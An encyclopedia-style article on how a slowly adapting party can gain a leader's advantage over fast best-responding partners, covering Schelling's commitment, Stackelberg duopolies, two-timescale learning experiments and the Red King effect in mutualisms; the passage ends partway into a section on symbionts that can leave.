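# Slow adaptation as commitment against fast best-responding partners

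## Commitment and the advantage of moving first

Slow adaptation as commitment is an idea in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It concerns two parties who keep adjusting to each other at different speeds. If the quick party keeps adjusting to the slow one, the slow one may end up as well placed as if it had moved first and could not take the move back. This may be surprising, because the quick party can take up openings and drop mistakes sooner. Biologists first applied the idea to species that live in partnership, and social scientists later applied it to groups of people who bargain with each other. It builds on an older and better understood idea, that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to change course.

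### Two demands, two stable outcomes

The problem arises even in a small game. Two players each ask for more or less of something they both want. If one asks for more and the other for less, the first gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both ask for more, both get nothing. If both ask for less, each gets *x*, which is below 2. The table gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second player asks for less | Second player asks for more |
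|---|---|---|
| **First player asks for less** | *x*, *x* | 1, 2 |
| **First player asks for more** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

*The Cultural Red King Effect* (Cailin O'Connor, 2017) uses this two-demand game to study bargaining between unequal groups. When *x* is below 1, two modest demands are wasteful, and the players mainly need to coordinate on opposite actions. When *x* is between 1 and 2, the game becomes hawk-dove, also called chicken. Both sides do well if both show restraint, but each would do better if only the other did.

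A player's best response is the action that gives the highest payoff, given what the other player is doing. The best response to a demand for more is to ask for less, since 1 is more than 0. The best response to a demand for less is to ask for more, since 2 is more than *x*. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The two-demand game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In one, the first player asks for more and the second asks for less, and in the other they do the reverse. Both players prefer either outcome to a collision, but each prefers the one in which they ask for more.

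There is a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise. If the other player asks for less with probability *p*, asking for more yields 2*p* on average and asking for less yields *px* + (1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* = 1/(3 − *x*). With *x* = 1, each player asks for less half the time, so a quarter of encounters end in collision and each player averages 1, the same as a player who always asks for less. This equilibrium is also unstable when players adjust. If one player becomes slightly more likely to ask for less, the other does better by asking for more, which makes asking for less even more attractive to the first. The pair then moves towards one of the two lopsided outcomes.

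So best responses explain why somebody gives way. They leave open who it will be, because the payoffs are the same for both players.

### Winning by losing an option

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) examined how tactics can affect which deal two sides reach. Any point in a bargaining range is better for both sides than no deal, so each side would retreat if it had to, and each knows this about the other. Schelling argued that a voluntary and irreversible sacrifice of choice often settles the outcome, because "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

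The best-known illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. In the version that O'Connor credits to Schelling, one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver can still turn, and now has to choose between swerving and crashing. The first driver gains an advantage by having one option fewer, because the other driver knows it. In the two-demand game, throwing out the wheel corresponds to fixing the demand for more. The best response is to ask for less, which gives the first player 2 and the other 1.

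Commitment means being unable or unwilling to change a strategy, in a way that the other side takes into account or adjusts to. Schelling gives the example of a buyer who would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he just says "I won't go higher", the seller has no reason to believe him, since the seller knows that he would. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even a price of $16,001 would then cost him $21,001 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He now has good reason to refuse any higher price, and the seller can only accept his offer or reject it.

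The tactic works only if the seller sees the commitment and understands it; otherwise the buyer has given up flexibility and gained nothing. The commitment also has to hold. In the house example, the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party would collect nothing if the house sold at $16,000, so it would gain by accepting. A bet with many scattered people would be harder to cancel, which is one reason the tactic depends so much on legal and institutional detail.

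Schelling imagined a culture in which everybody treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. In conversation, whoever first attaches them to an offer wins. If the parties bargain by letter, though, each may sign a binding demand before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale, although both wanted one. This is the collision in the two-demand game, where both players get 0. In such a culture, it can even help to be known to be unable to receive messages. A bargainer in that position cannot learn of the other's commitment in time to be deterred by it, so it is up to the party who can still receive messages to avoid a stalemate.

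Schelling compared commitment in bargaining to the "last clear chance", a doctrine in accident law. Two parties may both have helped cause an accident, but one may still have been able to prevent it after the other no longer could. A bargainer who commits leaves the other side with the last chance to prevent the bad outcome, and the other side does so by accepting worse terms.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling in 1993 dated the idea of binding oneself to his years as a graduate student, when he says he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory but not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he saw the idea at work all the time. As Philippe Fontaine recounts in a study of Schelling's career, American policy discussions by the mid-1950s centered on how to demonstrate the country's commitment to the "free world", and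 Schelling's answer was to restrict one's own options.

Commitment is an uncomfortable strategy when war will follow if neither side yields. Lawrence Freedman, a scholar of war studies, wrote in the New Statesman in 2017 about leaders who try to appear mad to gain an advantage in bargaining. Nobody believes in the madness if they can switch it on and off. But if it is real, they may actually bring about disaster. Commitment in general has this problem, because the same inability to back down that makes it persuasive also makes it harmful when the other side doesn't yield.

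### Leader, follower and the value of leading

Game theorists describe the orderly version of this situation with a pair of roles named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who wrote about markets with two sellers in 1934. A Stackelberg leader fixes a strategy first. A Stackelberg follower observes it and best-responds. The Stackelberg value is the most a leader can get when the follower best-responds to the leader's strategy. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, give a definition that amounts to

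$$V = \max_{\alpha}\ \max_{b \in BR(\alpha)} u(\alpha, b)$$

where $u$ is the leader's payoff, $\alpha$ is any strategy of the leader's, random mixtures included, and $BR(\alpha)$ is the set of the follower's best responses to it. Where the follower is indifferent between several, the definition assumes the one that suits the leader.

As Deng and colleagues note, the Stackelberg value is never below what the leader would get in any Nash equilibrium, because the leader can always commit to its own part of that equilibrium, and the follower's part is then a best response. In the two-demand game the value is 2, the highest payoff in the game. Commitment helps the leader only when the follower can avoid a loss of its own by giving way. If one player's gain is always exactly the other's loss, the Stackelberg value equals the ordinary equilibrium payoff, so leading brings no advantage.

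A market with two sellers makes the size of the advantage concrete. Let the sellers bring quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the same good to market, with no costs, and let the price be $1 - q_1 - q_2$. The first seller earns

$$q_1(1 - q_1 - q_2)$$

and, taking $q_2$ as given, earns most by selling $q_1 = (1 - q_2)/2$, half of whatever room the other seller leaves. The second seller's best response has the same form. If they choose simultaneously, the only pair of quantities that are best responses to each other is 1/3 and 1/3. The price is then 1/3 and each seller earns 1/9, or about 0.111.

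If the first seller instead commits irrevocably to a quantity $q_1$ before the second chooses, it knows that the second will sell $(1 - q_1)/2$. The price will also be $(1 - q_1)/2$, so the first seller will earn $q_1(1 - q_1)/2$, which is largest at $q_1 = 1/2$. The follower then sells 1/4, the price falls to 1/4, and the leader earns 0.125 while the follower earns 0.0625. Compared with simultaneous choice, the leader gains about 0.014 and the follower loses about 0.049. If both sellers try to lead and each brings 1/2, the price is zero and neither earns anything, like Schelling's bargainers whose letters crossed in the post.

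In the two-demand game, commitment only selects between two equilibria. A player who has secured the larger demand has no reason to abandon it, because it is a best response to what the other player is now doing. The leading seller, by contrast, is not playing a best response. With the follower at 1/4, the leader could raise its earnings from 0.125 to about 0.141 by cutting back to 3/8. But a leader known to cut back would lose its advantage, because the follower would expand in turn and successive adjustments would bring both sellers back to 1/3. To keep its lead, the seller must pass up the small gain for as long as the arrangement lasts. This will matter for a party that adapts slowly but still moves towards its own best response.

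Leading is not always the better role. Suppose two sellers offer similar but not identical goods and set prices, and each one's sales are 1, minus its own price, plus half the rival's price. If they choose simultaneously, both charge 2/3 and earn about 0.444. If one leads, it charges about 0.714 and earns 0.446, while the follower charges 0.679 and earns 0.460. Both earn more than under simultaneous choice, but the follower gains more than the leader. In *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, von Stengel (2010) showed that in a broad class of symmetric games between two firms, the follower earns either more than the leader, as with these prices, or less than under simultaneous choice, as with the quantities above. So even if slow adaptation amounts to leading, it beats fast adaptation only in games where leading is the better role, such as the two-demand game.

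### Dividing a fixed sum

Bargaining over a sum of money needs a slightly richer model, because people can split the sum evenly. In the Nash demand game, two players each claim a share of a fixed sum, here 10. Both receive what they claimed if the claims total 10 or less, and both get nothing otherwise. Every pair of positive claims that totals exactly 10 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who claimed more would get nothing and a player who claimed less would receive a smaller share.

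O'Connor simplifies the game by allowing only three claims: 5, and a low and a high claim that add up to 10. With claims of 4, 5 and 6, there are three pure-strategy equilibria, an even split and two unequal ones. A leader would claim 6, and the follower's best response is 4. With claims of 1, 5 and 9, a leader would claim 9, and the follower would claim 1 because that is still better than nothing. In the two-demand game with *x* = 1, the players divide 3 and can claim only 1 or 2. That game has no even split, so it lacks an equilibrium that favours neither player and could serve as a baseline for measuring a leader's gain.

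### From being bound to being slow

The claim is that a side can get a leader's payoff merely by adapting slowly, without a deliberate commitment such as throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. One party revises its strategy rarely or in small steps, while the other revises often and best-responds to the first party's current strategy, so the slow party looks fixed to the fast one. O'Connor explicitly makes this comparison for species that evolve at different rates: the fast species "swerves" because it does better by accommodating the slow species while that species is not changing.

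If the claim is right, it removes the most demanding of Schelling's conditions, that the buyer must prove to the seller that he is bound. A slow party need not prove this to a partner that adjusts by trial and error, because such a partner reacts to the behaviour it encounters without needing to understand why that behaviour persists. But a slow party starts from wherever its history has left it and keeps moving, rather than choosing its position with the partner's reply in mind, as a leader does. Whether slowness yields leadership therefore depends on the starting point and on how both sides adjust.

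The advantage also depends on whether a party is slow to change its rule or its moves. A rule specifies what to do in each case, and a move is what the rule prescribes in one encounter. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), writing about the Cuban missile crisis, describe a threat in Schelling's sense as a "response rule". A party can keep the threat "If you cut your price, I will cut mine" unchanged for twenty years and still set a different price every week. It is then slow to change its rule but quick to respond within each encounter.

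Slow adaptation gives a side no advantage if its fixed rule is to best-respond to moves it has already seen. Suppose the slow side in the two-demand game sees the other's demand before making its own, and its long-standing rule is to ask for less when the other asks for more, and for more when the other asks for less. The quick side soon learns that asking for more always works, so it collects 2 in every encounter and the slow side collects 1 for as long as the rule lasts. Similarly, if a seller's fixed rule is to see what the rival has shipped and then fill half the remaining room, the rival ships 1/2 and the seller earns the follower's 0.0625.

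A slow rule can also earn more than any fixed move. Suppose a seller follows the rule "if you sell next to nothing, I sell 1/2; if you sell more, I flood the market until the price is zero". A rival that adapts to this rule sells next to nothing, because that earns slightly more than zero. The slow seller then earns close to 0.25, twice what a leader with a fixed quantity earns. Flooding the market would also wipe out the slow seller's own income, so a seller free to reconsider at that point would be tempted not to do it. The threat is believable because the seller is slow to change its rule. In each of these cases the quick side adapts to the slow side's whole rule, including whatever the rule concedes to a partner that pushes.

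## How a difference in speed changes the outcome

Slowness can help a party in two ways. In a game with several stable outcomes, a difference in speed can make the pair more likely to reach the one that the slow party prefers. Even in a game with only one stable outcome, a slow party may be able to get a leader's payoff, which can be higher than its equilibrium payoff. Biologists have models of symbiosis that fit each case. The first benefit requires only a favourable starting point, while the second also depends on how the slow party judges its own moves.

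### Tilting the choice between equilibria

Suppose that two large populations play the two-demand game, and that members of one meet members of the other at random. In the slow population, a share $s$ currently asks for more and the rest ask for less. Hold that share still and let the fast population adjust fully. A fast player who asks for more gets 2 from each modest partner and nothing from the others, an average of $2(1-s)$. A fast player who asks for less gets $x$ from each modest partner and 1 from each demanding one, an average of $x(1-s) + s$. Asking for less therefore pays better when

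$$s > \frac{2-x}{3-x}$$

Above this threshold, the whole fast population comes to ask for less. Members of the slow population then do best by asking for more, so $s$ rises, which gives the fast population even more reason to keep asking for less. Below the threshold, the fast population comes to ask for more, and the slow population gradually comes to ask for less.

If the slow population is equally likely to start at any share between 0 and 1, it ends up with the larger demand with probability $1/(3-x)$.

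| Payoff *x* when both ask for less | Share of the slow side that must ask for more | Chance that the slow side ends with the larger demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Slowness helps when *x* is above 1, makes no difference at 1 and hurts below it. If half of the slow population asks for more, a fast player averages 1 by asking for more and (*x* + 1)/2 by asking for less. With *x* = 1.5, asking for less yields 1.25, so the fast side asks for less. With *x* = 0, it yields 0.5, so the fast side asks for more. The fast side settles first, on the demand with the higher average payoff against an evenly split population, and this leaves the other role to the slow side.

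A real difference in speed is smaller than the one between a frozen population and an instantly adjusting one. O'Connor lets both populations move under the replicator dynamics, a model in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds its population's average, and makes one population *m* times as fast as the other. Each stable outcome then has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the process ends there. If $f$ is the share of the fast population that asks for more, the boundary between the two basins is the rising curve on which

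$$f^{\,2-x}(1-f) = C\,\bigl[s^{\,2-x}(1-s)\bigr]^{m}$$

with the constant $C$ chosen so that the curve passes through the unstable equilibrium. For *x* = 1.5 and evenly spread starting points, the slow side ends with the larger demand half the time at equal speeds, about 56% of the time if the other side is three times as fast, and about 61% if it is ten times as fast. As O'Connor points out, the effect has a ceiling, because the boundary has to pass through the unstable equilibrium at any speed. The ceiling here is the 2/3 in the table.

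In the Nash demand game, where the players can also split the sum evenly, being slow differs more from being a leader. Suppose the possible claims are 4, 5 and 6. A claim of 4 always succeeds, a claim of 5 succeeds unless the partner claims 6, and a claim of 6 succeeds only against a claim of 4. If the slow side's claims stay fixed, the fast side does better by claiming 4 than 5 once more than a fifth of the slow side claims 6. If every mix of the three claims is equally likely at the start, the slow side ends up with 6 about 62% of the time, 5 about 30% of the time and 4 about 8% of the time. With claims of 1, 5 and 9, however, the fast side will not settle for 1 unless more than four-fifths of the slow side claims 9. The slow side then ends up with 9 only about 3% of the time and 1 about 43% of the time, whereas a true leader would get 9 every time. In O'Connor's simulations, where both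 populations move, slowness also helps with claims of 4, 5 and 6 but hurts once the low claim is below 3.

All these percentages depend on starting points being evenly spread, but parties with a history rarely start at a random point. Suppose that *x* = 1.5 and that one member in ten asks for more in both populations. The share of the slow side asking for more is below the threshold of 1/3, so the fast side moves to the larger demand first and keeps it. If half of each population asks for more, the fast side retreats instead. The payoffs and speeds are the same in both cases, but slowness commits a side to the position it starts from, which may be a bad one.

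### Getting a leader's payoff

The market with two sellers has only one equilibrium, in which each sells 1/3 and earns about 0.111, so a difference in speed cannot favor one equilibrium over another. A leader would sell 1/2 and earn 0.125, which raises the question of whether a slow seller can do the same.

Let the first seller be slow, and let the rival always have time to reach its best response, $q_2 = (1-q_1)/2$. Suppose the slow seller nudges its output in whichever direction raises its own profit, taking the rival's output as given. It then follows the slope of its profit in its own output alone, which is called its own gradient:

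$$\frac{\partial}{\partial q_1}\, q_1(1-q_1-q_2) = 1 - 2q_1 - q_2$$

Once the rival has adjusted, the slow seller's marginal profit, holding the rival's output fixed, is $(1-3q_1)/2$, which is positive when $q_1$ is below 1/3 and negative when it is above. The slow seller therefore ends at 1/3, however slowly it moves. Even if it starts at the leader's output of 1/2, each small cut raises its profit until the rival expands, so it gradually loses the leader's advantage.

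Slowness prolongs the seller's lead. If the seller moves by 1% of the slope each round, it closes half of the gap between 1/2 and 1/3 in about 46 rounds, and if it moves by 0.1%, in about 460. A seller that cares mostly about the next hundred rounds could do quite well this way. But a slow seller can also start too low. At an output of 0.1 it earns 0.045, and it takes just as long to close half of the gap to 1/3.

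The result changes if the slow seller judges each change by the profit it earns after the rival has responded. Starting from 1/3, suppose it raises its output to 0.35. Before the rival reacts, its profit falls from 0.1111 to 0.1108, so an impatient seller would undo the change. The rival then cuts back from 0.333 to 0.325, the price recovers, and the slow seller earns 0.1138. A patient seller keeps the change and tries another. It now follows the total derivative of its profit, which adds the effect of the rival's reply:

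$$(1 - 2q_1 - q_2) + (-q_1)\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The first bracket is the own gradient. In the added term, $-q_1$ is the change in the slow seller's profit when the rival produces one more unit, and $-1/2$ is the change in the rival's output when the slow seller produces one more unit. With the rival at its best response, the sum is $1/2 - q_1$, which is zero at the leader's output, $q_1 = 1/2$.

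The theory of learning algorithms has a general version of this argument. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) analyses two players who improve their choices in small, noisy steps. The follower uses its own gradient and the leader uses the total derivative. The leader's steps also shrink faster, so the ratio of its step size to the follower's tends to zero. Mathematicians call this a two-timescale process. The leader barely moves while the follower adjusts, so the follower can be treated as having already finished adjusting each time the leader moves.

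Fiez and colleagues simulated a market with two sellers, whose unit costs were 5 and 2. When both followed their own gradients with equal step sizes, they settled at the Nash equilibrium, with outputs of 30.67 and 33.67. When the high-cost seller moved more slowly and followed the total derivative, they settled at 46 and 26. The high-cost seller's profit rose from about 944 to about 1,048, while the low-cost seller's fell from about 1,115 to about 660. But the simulation changed both the high-cost seller's speed and the derivative it followed, and the example above suggests that changing speed alone would have had no lasting effect. Chasnov and Ratliff, two of the three researchers, later confirmed with Burden that if both players follow their own gradients, changing their speeds does not change the points where the process can come to rest.

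The general version also has weaker guarantees than the market example suggests. Fiez and colleagues warn that outside games of pure conflict, the process can cycle or settle at a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium. When there are several Stackelberg equilibria, the starting point again affects which one the process reaches. In another of their simulations, two players choose positions on a circle, and each wants to be near a favourite spot and far from the other player. The game has two Stackelberg equilibria, on different sides of that spot, and which one the leader reaches depends on where the players begin.

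### How a slow party comes to count the reply

The formula requires the slow seller to know how its rival will respond, but in practice the seller may not need to know anything about the rival, as long as it measures its own results late enough.

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested this with twenty people, each playing against a machine. Each person moved a mouse or touched a screen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height was the person's cost, and it also depended on an action by the machine that the person could not see. The machine followed its own gradient, at seven speeds. With the slowest machine, play stayed close to the Nash equilibrium, so being slow did not make the machine the leader. With the fastest, play shifted to the outcome in which the human leads, and the humans' costs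 fell.

The participants had no model of the machine and were not told to lead. But when a machine reacts almost at once, the height of the bar already includes its reaction, so anyone searching for the shortest bar is in effect following the total derivative. The game was abstract and the group was small, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for how often it operates outside a laboratory.

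The same thing can happen over weeks. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied institutions that classify people, such as banks that score loan applicants, and the people who adapt to the scores. They argue that who leads depends on how often each side updates, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that the institution leads. In one of their examples, a company retrains its spam filter every few hours, while spammers rewrite their emails once a week. Most of the clicks a spammer counts in a week come from emails that got past the retrained filter. The old filter hardly affects the total, so a spammer who keeps whatever worked best over a week becomes the leader. If the company kept the same filter for months, the spammers would follow.

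Zrnic and colleagues also mention ride-hailing drivers who have noticed that fares rise quickly when cars are scarce. Some drivers occasionally agree to log off together, wait until the fare rises, and log back on. Logging off would make no sense if they treated the current fare as fixed.

A party can also move quickly but change the rule behind its moves slowly, and machines did much better this way. In a further experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, with twenty other people, the machine responded at once to each person's action by multiplying it by a number that changed only between trials. The machine ran pairs of trials with slightly different numbers, compared its own results, and moved the number in the direction that improved them. After ten rounds, play had shifted from the outcome in which the human is the leader to the machine's own optimum, which was worse for the humans. The people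 were still responding well to what they saw on the screen, but they were adapting to the machine's rule, and the machine compared rules by its results after people had adapted.

### Whether leading is worth having

The earlier example of two sellers who set prices shows how small the prize can be. The fast seller's best response there is to charge

$$p_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}p_1$$

so it raises its price by a quarter of any increase by the slow seller. A slow seller that follows its own gradient ends at the simultaneous price and gains nothing. One that waits for the reply goes up to the leader's price, but the fast seller follows it only part of the way and undercuts it. Slowness has helped the slow seller a little, and its rival about eight times as much.

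The economist Esther Gal-Or found in 1985 that, between two identical players, moving first is better if best responses slope downwards, meaning that each player does less when the other does more. Moving second is better if they slope upwards. Best responses usually slope downwards when firms choose quantities and upwards when they choose prices, which matters for anyone looking for an advantage of slowness in data on pricing software. According to *Demand-Induced Endogenous Price Leadership*, when best responses in prices slope upwards, both firms still prefer taking turns, in either order, to choosing simultaneously. Both sellers therefore benefit from a difference in speed, though each would rather be the faster one.

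Amir and Stepanova showed in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly* that a seller with a large enough cost advantage does better by leading than by following, even when the sellers compete on price. In the example above, the advantage has to be very large. If the first seller has no costs, it prefers to lead only when its rival's unit cost is above about 1.21, and a rival with a unit cost much above 1.4 could not make any profitable sales.

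Sometimes an institution does better by following. Zrnic and colleagues analyse a case in which an institution uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and people alter their data to get a more favourable prediction. Both sides do better when the people lead and the institution keeps refitting its model to them than when the institution leads by holding its model fixed.

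Leading is most dangerous in a game of pure conflict. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A slow player cannot make yielding worthwhile for its opponent by holding firm. If it shows heads 60% of the time, a fast opponent soon learns to win 60% of the rounds. The slow player can protect itself only by showing heads and tails equally often and unpredictably, and then it breaks even.

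Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, studied how this game plays out between two evolving populations, such as hosts and parasites. The losing population has to wait until a useful variant appears and spreads, and then the other population is losing. In their simulations, the slower population spent more time losing in the long run, whether its slowness came from longer generations, fewer mutations, weaker selection or smaller numbers. They also derived a formula for the case in which mutations are rare and the populations are otherwise equal. It implies that, if selection is strong, a population that produces new variants a tenth as often as its opponent spends about ten times as long losing as winning.

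### What the argument requires

Slow adaptation works as a commitment only under fairly demanding conditions:

1. **Yielding has to pay.** The fast party must do better by accommodating the slow one than by fighting it, and the slow party must do better as leader than as follower. The two-demand game meets both conditions. Matching pennies fails the first, and price competition between similar sellers usually fails the second.

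2. **The slow party needs a good position or a good way of finding one.** If it only follows its own gradient, it depends on where it starts, and it can keep only a position that is already a best response to the other side's reply. To hold a better position, like the leading seller's 1/2, it has to stay put altogether or judge its moves after the reply has come in.

3. **The fast party has to finish adjusting in time.** Its adjustment must also settle down. If it goes round in circles while the slow party stands still, the slow party has no stable reply to exploit.

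4. **The difference in speed has to last.** Zrnic and colleagues assume that an online platform can watch how fast its users adapt and then choose to update more or less often than they do. A party with that freedom can be slow whenever slowness pays. In the two-demand game, if both sides hold on to the larger demand, they both get nothing until one of them moves.

5. **The fast party has to respond only to present behaviour.** Suppose the slow side in the two-demand game asks for more, but would give way after 100 collisions in a row. A fast partner that looks only at the present concedes and gets 1 in each encounter. A partner that looks ahead could hold out, get nothing 100 times and then get 2 in every encounter. It would catch up with the partner that conceded after 200 encounters and stay ahead from then on. Against a partner like this, the slow side's demand is safe only if the two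 will not deal with each other for that long, or if the partner cares too little about the future to wait.

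## Slow hosts and fast symbionts

Ants protect the caterpillars of many lycaenid butterflies from parasites, and the caterpillars feed the ants a secretion rich in sugar and protein. Both gain, but each would gain more if it gave less and received more. Individuals inherit a tendency to give or demand a certain amount rather than negotiating it, and the tendencies of those that leave more offspring spread. The University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002) gives this example in announcing a model of how evolution divides such benefits. Biologists call a partnership that benefits both species a mutualism. When one partner lives on or inside the other, the larger is the host and the smaller is the symbiont.

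### Two species with tied hands

*The Red King effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann 2003) models two large, well-mixed species playing what amounts to the two-demand game. Each individual is either selfish, asking for more, or generous, asking for less. Both species evolve under the replicator dynamics, but at different rates. In the end one species is wholly selfish and the other wholly generous. As in O'Connor's later version, evolving more slowly helps a species when *x*, the payoff to each of two generous partners, is above 1, and hurts it when *x* is below 1.

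Biologists had long used the name "Red Queen effect" for arms races, such as those between parasites and their hosts, in which faster evolution is an advantage. The name comes from the chess piece in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place. In a Red King effect, by contrast, the slower-evolving population gets the larger share.

The effect is moderate in this model. Gokhale and Traulsen (2012), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, reran the model with *x* = 1.5 and one species evolving at an eighth of the other's rate. The formula for the boundary between the two basins of attraction implies that the slow species then gets the larger share from about 60% of starting points, compared with 50% at equal rates.

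In a book chapter from the same year, Bergstrom and Lachmann explained the advantage much as Schelling might have. Slow evolution "effectively ties the hands of a species", which lets it commit to threats. In the ant example, some ants may evolve to look for food elsewhere when the caterpillars offer little, which favours caterpillars that offer more. But if the ants do not leave, they eventually evolve to accept less, and their rate of evolution determines how long they can hold out.

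But a slow species does not choose the mix it is bound to. According to the Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003), it benefits if most initial encounters are between two selfish partners, and loses out if most are between two generous ones.

Bergstrom and Lachmann also found that the slow species does even better when the populations are divided into local groups. Suppose the ants are selfish and the caterpillars generous in one valley, and the reverse is true in the next. Selfish ants with generous partners reproduce best, so most migrating ants come from the first valley. For the same reason, most of the caterpillars' descendants that migrate come from the second. Where the migrants meet, both species are mostly selfish, which is the starting point that favours the slow species.

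The advantage is less secure when many individuals interact at once, as when a crowd of ants tends one caterpillar. In a 20-player game that Gokhale and Traulsen studied, every player gets a benefit of 2 if at least one is generous, and the generous players share a loss of 1. Selfishness is the better choice once more than about 6% of the other species is generous, because somebody else will probably provide the benefit. From most starting points, the fast species therefore becomes selfish first and the slow one ends up generous. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found that rewards for cooperation, or payoffs that differ between the species, can also reverse the advantage.

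### The miser

In the two-demand game, a player who faces a demand for more does best by giving way, but many partnerships lack this feature. Supplying a plant with nitrogen takes energy, which a bacterium would do better to keep if the plant treated it the same either way. The plant has a similar reason to withhold sugar. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by withholding help whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both helped.

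If a host gives a fixed amount of help, its symbionts do best by taking the help and giving nothing back, however long the host keeps giving. Frean and Abraham (2004), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, showed that a slow host can still get almost all of the benefit if it keeps to a fixed rule instead of a fixed amount.

Let a symbiont help its host to a degree $s$ and let the host help the symbiont to a degree $h$, both between 0 and 1. Full help costs the giver $c$ and brings the receiver $b$, which is larger. The payoffs to the symbiont and the host are

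$$w_S = bh - cs, \qquad w_H = bs - ch$$

The host follows a rule that makes its help depend on the symbiont's:

$$h = H_0 + (H_1 - H_0)\,s$$

Here $H_0$ is what the host gives to a symbiont that does nothing for it, and $H_1$ is what it gives to one that helps fully. Putting this rule into the symbiont's payoff shows that the payoff changes with $s$ at the rate

$$b(H_1 - H_0) - c$$

If $H_1 - H_0$ is above $c/b$, every increase in help benefits the symbiont, so a symbiont that keeps adapting ends up helping fully. If the difference is below $c/b$, every increase leaves the symbiont worse off, so it ends up giving nothing. The host gets $b - cH_1$ in the first case and $-cH_0$ in the second. Its best rule is therefore to give nothing to a symbiont that does nothing and just over $c/b$ to one that helps fully. Frean and Abraham call a host with this rule a miser.

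The table shows what different rules bring when $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, once the symbiont has adapted.

| Host's rule | Symbiont's adapted reply | Host's payoff | Symbiont's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give full help whatever happens | Give nothing | −1 | 4 |
| Give nothing whatever happens | Give nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Match the symbiont's help | Help fully | 3 | 3 |
| Return half of the symbiont's help | Help fully | 3.5 | 1 |
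| Return just over a quarter | Help fully | About 3.75 | Just above 0 |
| Return a fifth | Give nothing | 0 | 0 |

No other rule could bring the host more than 3.75, because a symbiont can always secure a payoff of zero by giving nothing. Compared with matching, the miser gains 0.75 and the symbiont loses 3. The symbiont would do no better if giving reduced the giver's payoff by 0.1 instead of 1, because the miser would then need to return only a fortieth of what it receives.

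The miser immediately treats a helpful symbiont differently from an idle one, but its rule for doing so changes only over generations of hosts. A host that was also slow to respond to its symbionts would be in one of the first two rows of the table, with nothing to gain from them.

Frean and Abraham also let the symbiont's help depend on the host's, just as the host's depends on the symbiont's, to test whether the symbiont loses only because the model gives it no rule of its own. The pair then settles at a joint level of help, typically within 10 to 20 exchanges. If the symbiont's rule evolves fast enough, the threshold for the host is still $c/b$.

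They then simulated a population of 100 hosts, each with 25 symbionts. All hosts and symbionts began with random rules, and costs and benefits were the same for both species. Hosts competed with hosts, and symbionts competed with others inside the same host. In each comparison, a slightly altered copy of the individual with the higher payoff replaced the other. Symbionts went through at least 25 generations for every host generation. Each new host started with random symbionts, so it could not inherit a cooperative population from its parent.

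After about 20 host generations, the symbionts' average payoff had fallen below a tenth of the hosts', and it stayed there until the simulation ended at generation 100. Most hosts followed a strategy close to the miser's rule, and most symbionts cooperated almost unconditionally. Occasionally a mutation made a host slightly too mean. Its symbionts then evolved to stop helping, its payoff fell, and a more generous host replaced it.

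Frean and Abraham found that the result hardly changed when they prevented symbionts from responding to hosts. But when neither species could respond to the other, both soon stopped helping. Cooperation also collapsed when each host responded to the average help of its symbionts instead of to each one separately. This rule fails however slowly the host adapts, because all 25 symbionts get the same treatment and the one that helps least does better than its neighbours by the amount it saves.

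Real hosts may have trouble telling billions of microbes apart, but Frean and Abraham suggest a way around this. If a host benefits when its symbionts turn one chemical into another, it could release a substance that is poisonous wherever the first chemical remains. Symbionts that fail to convert that chemical would then be poisoned without the host having to identify them.

The miser closely resembles the extortioner, a strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An extortioner follows a rule that makes its gain a fixed multiple of its partner's, where each gain is measured from the payoff when neither cooperates. A partner that adapts to this rule does better by cooperating more, and the extortioner gains several times as much from each improvement. Within a single population, extortioners also meet each other. If each one's gain must be three times the other's, both gains must be zero,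 so extortion can become established only in very small populations. When the game is played between two species, an extortioner never meets members of its own species, so extortion can emerge in the species that evolves more slowly.

### When the symbiont can leave

In Frean and Abraham's simulation, symbionts stayed in their host until the host died. They accepted a payoff close to zero because nothing better was available. Frean and Abraham compare a symbiont that could leave to an employee who weighs a poor but secure job against the risk of looking for another.

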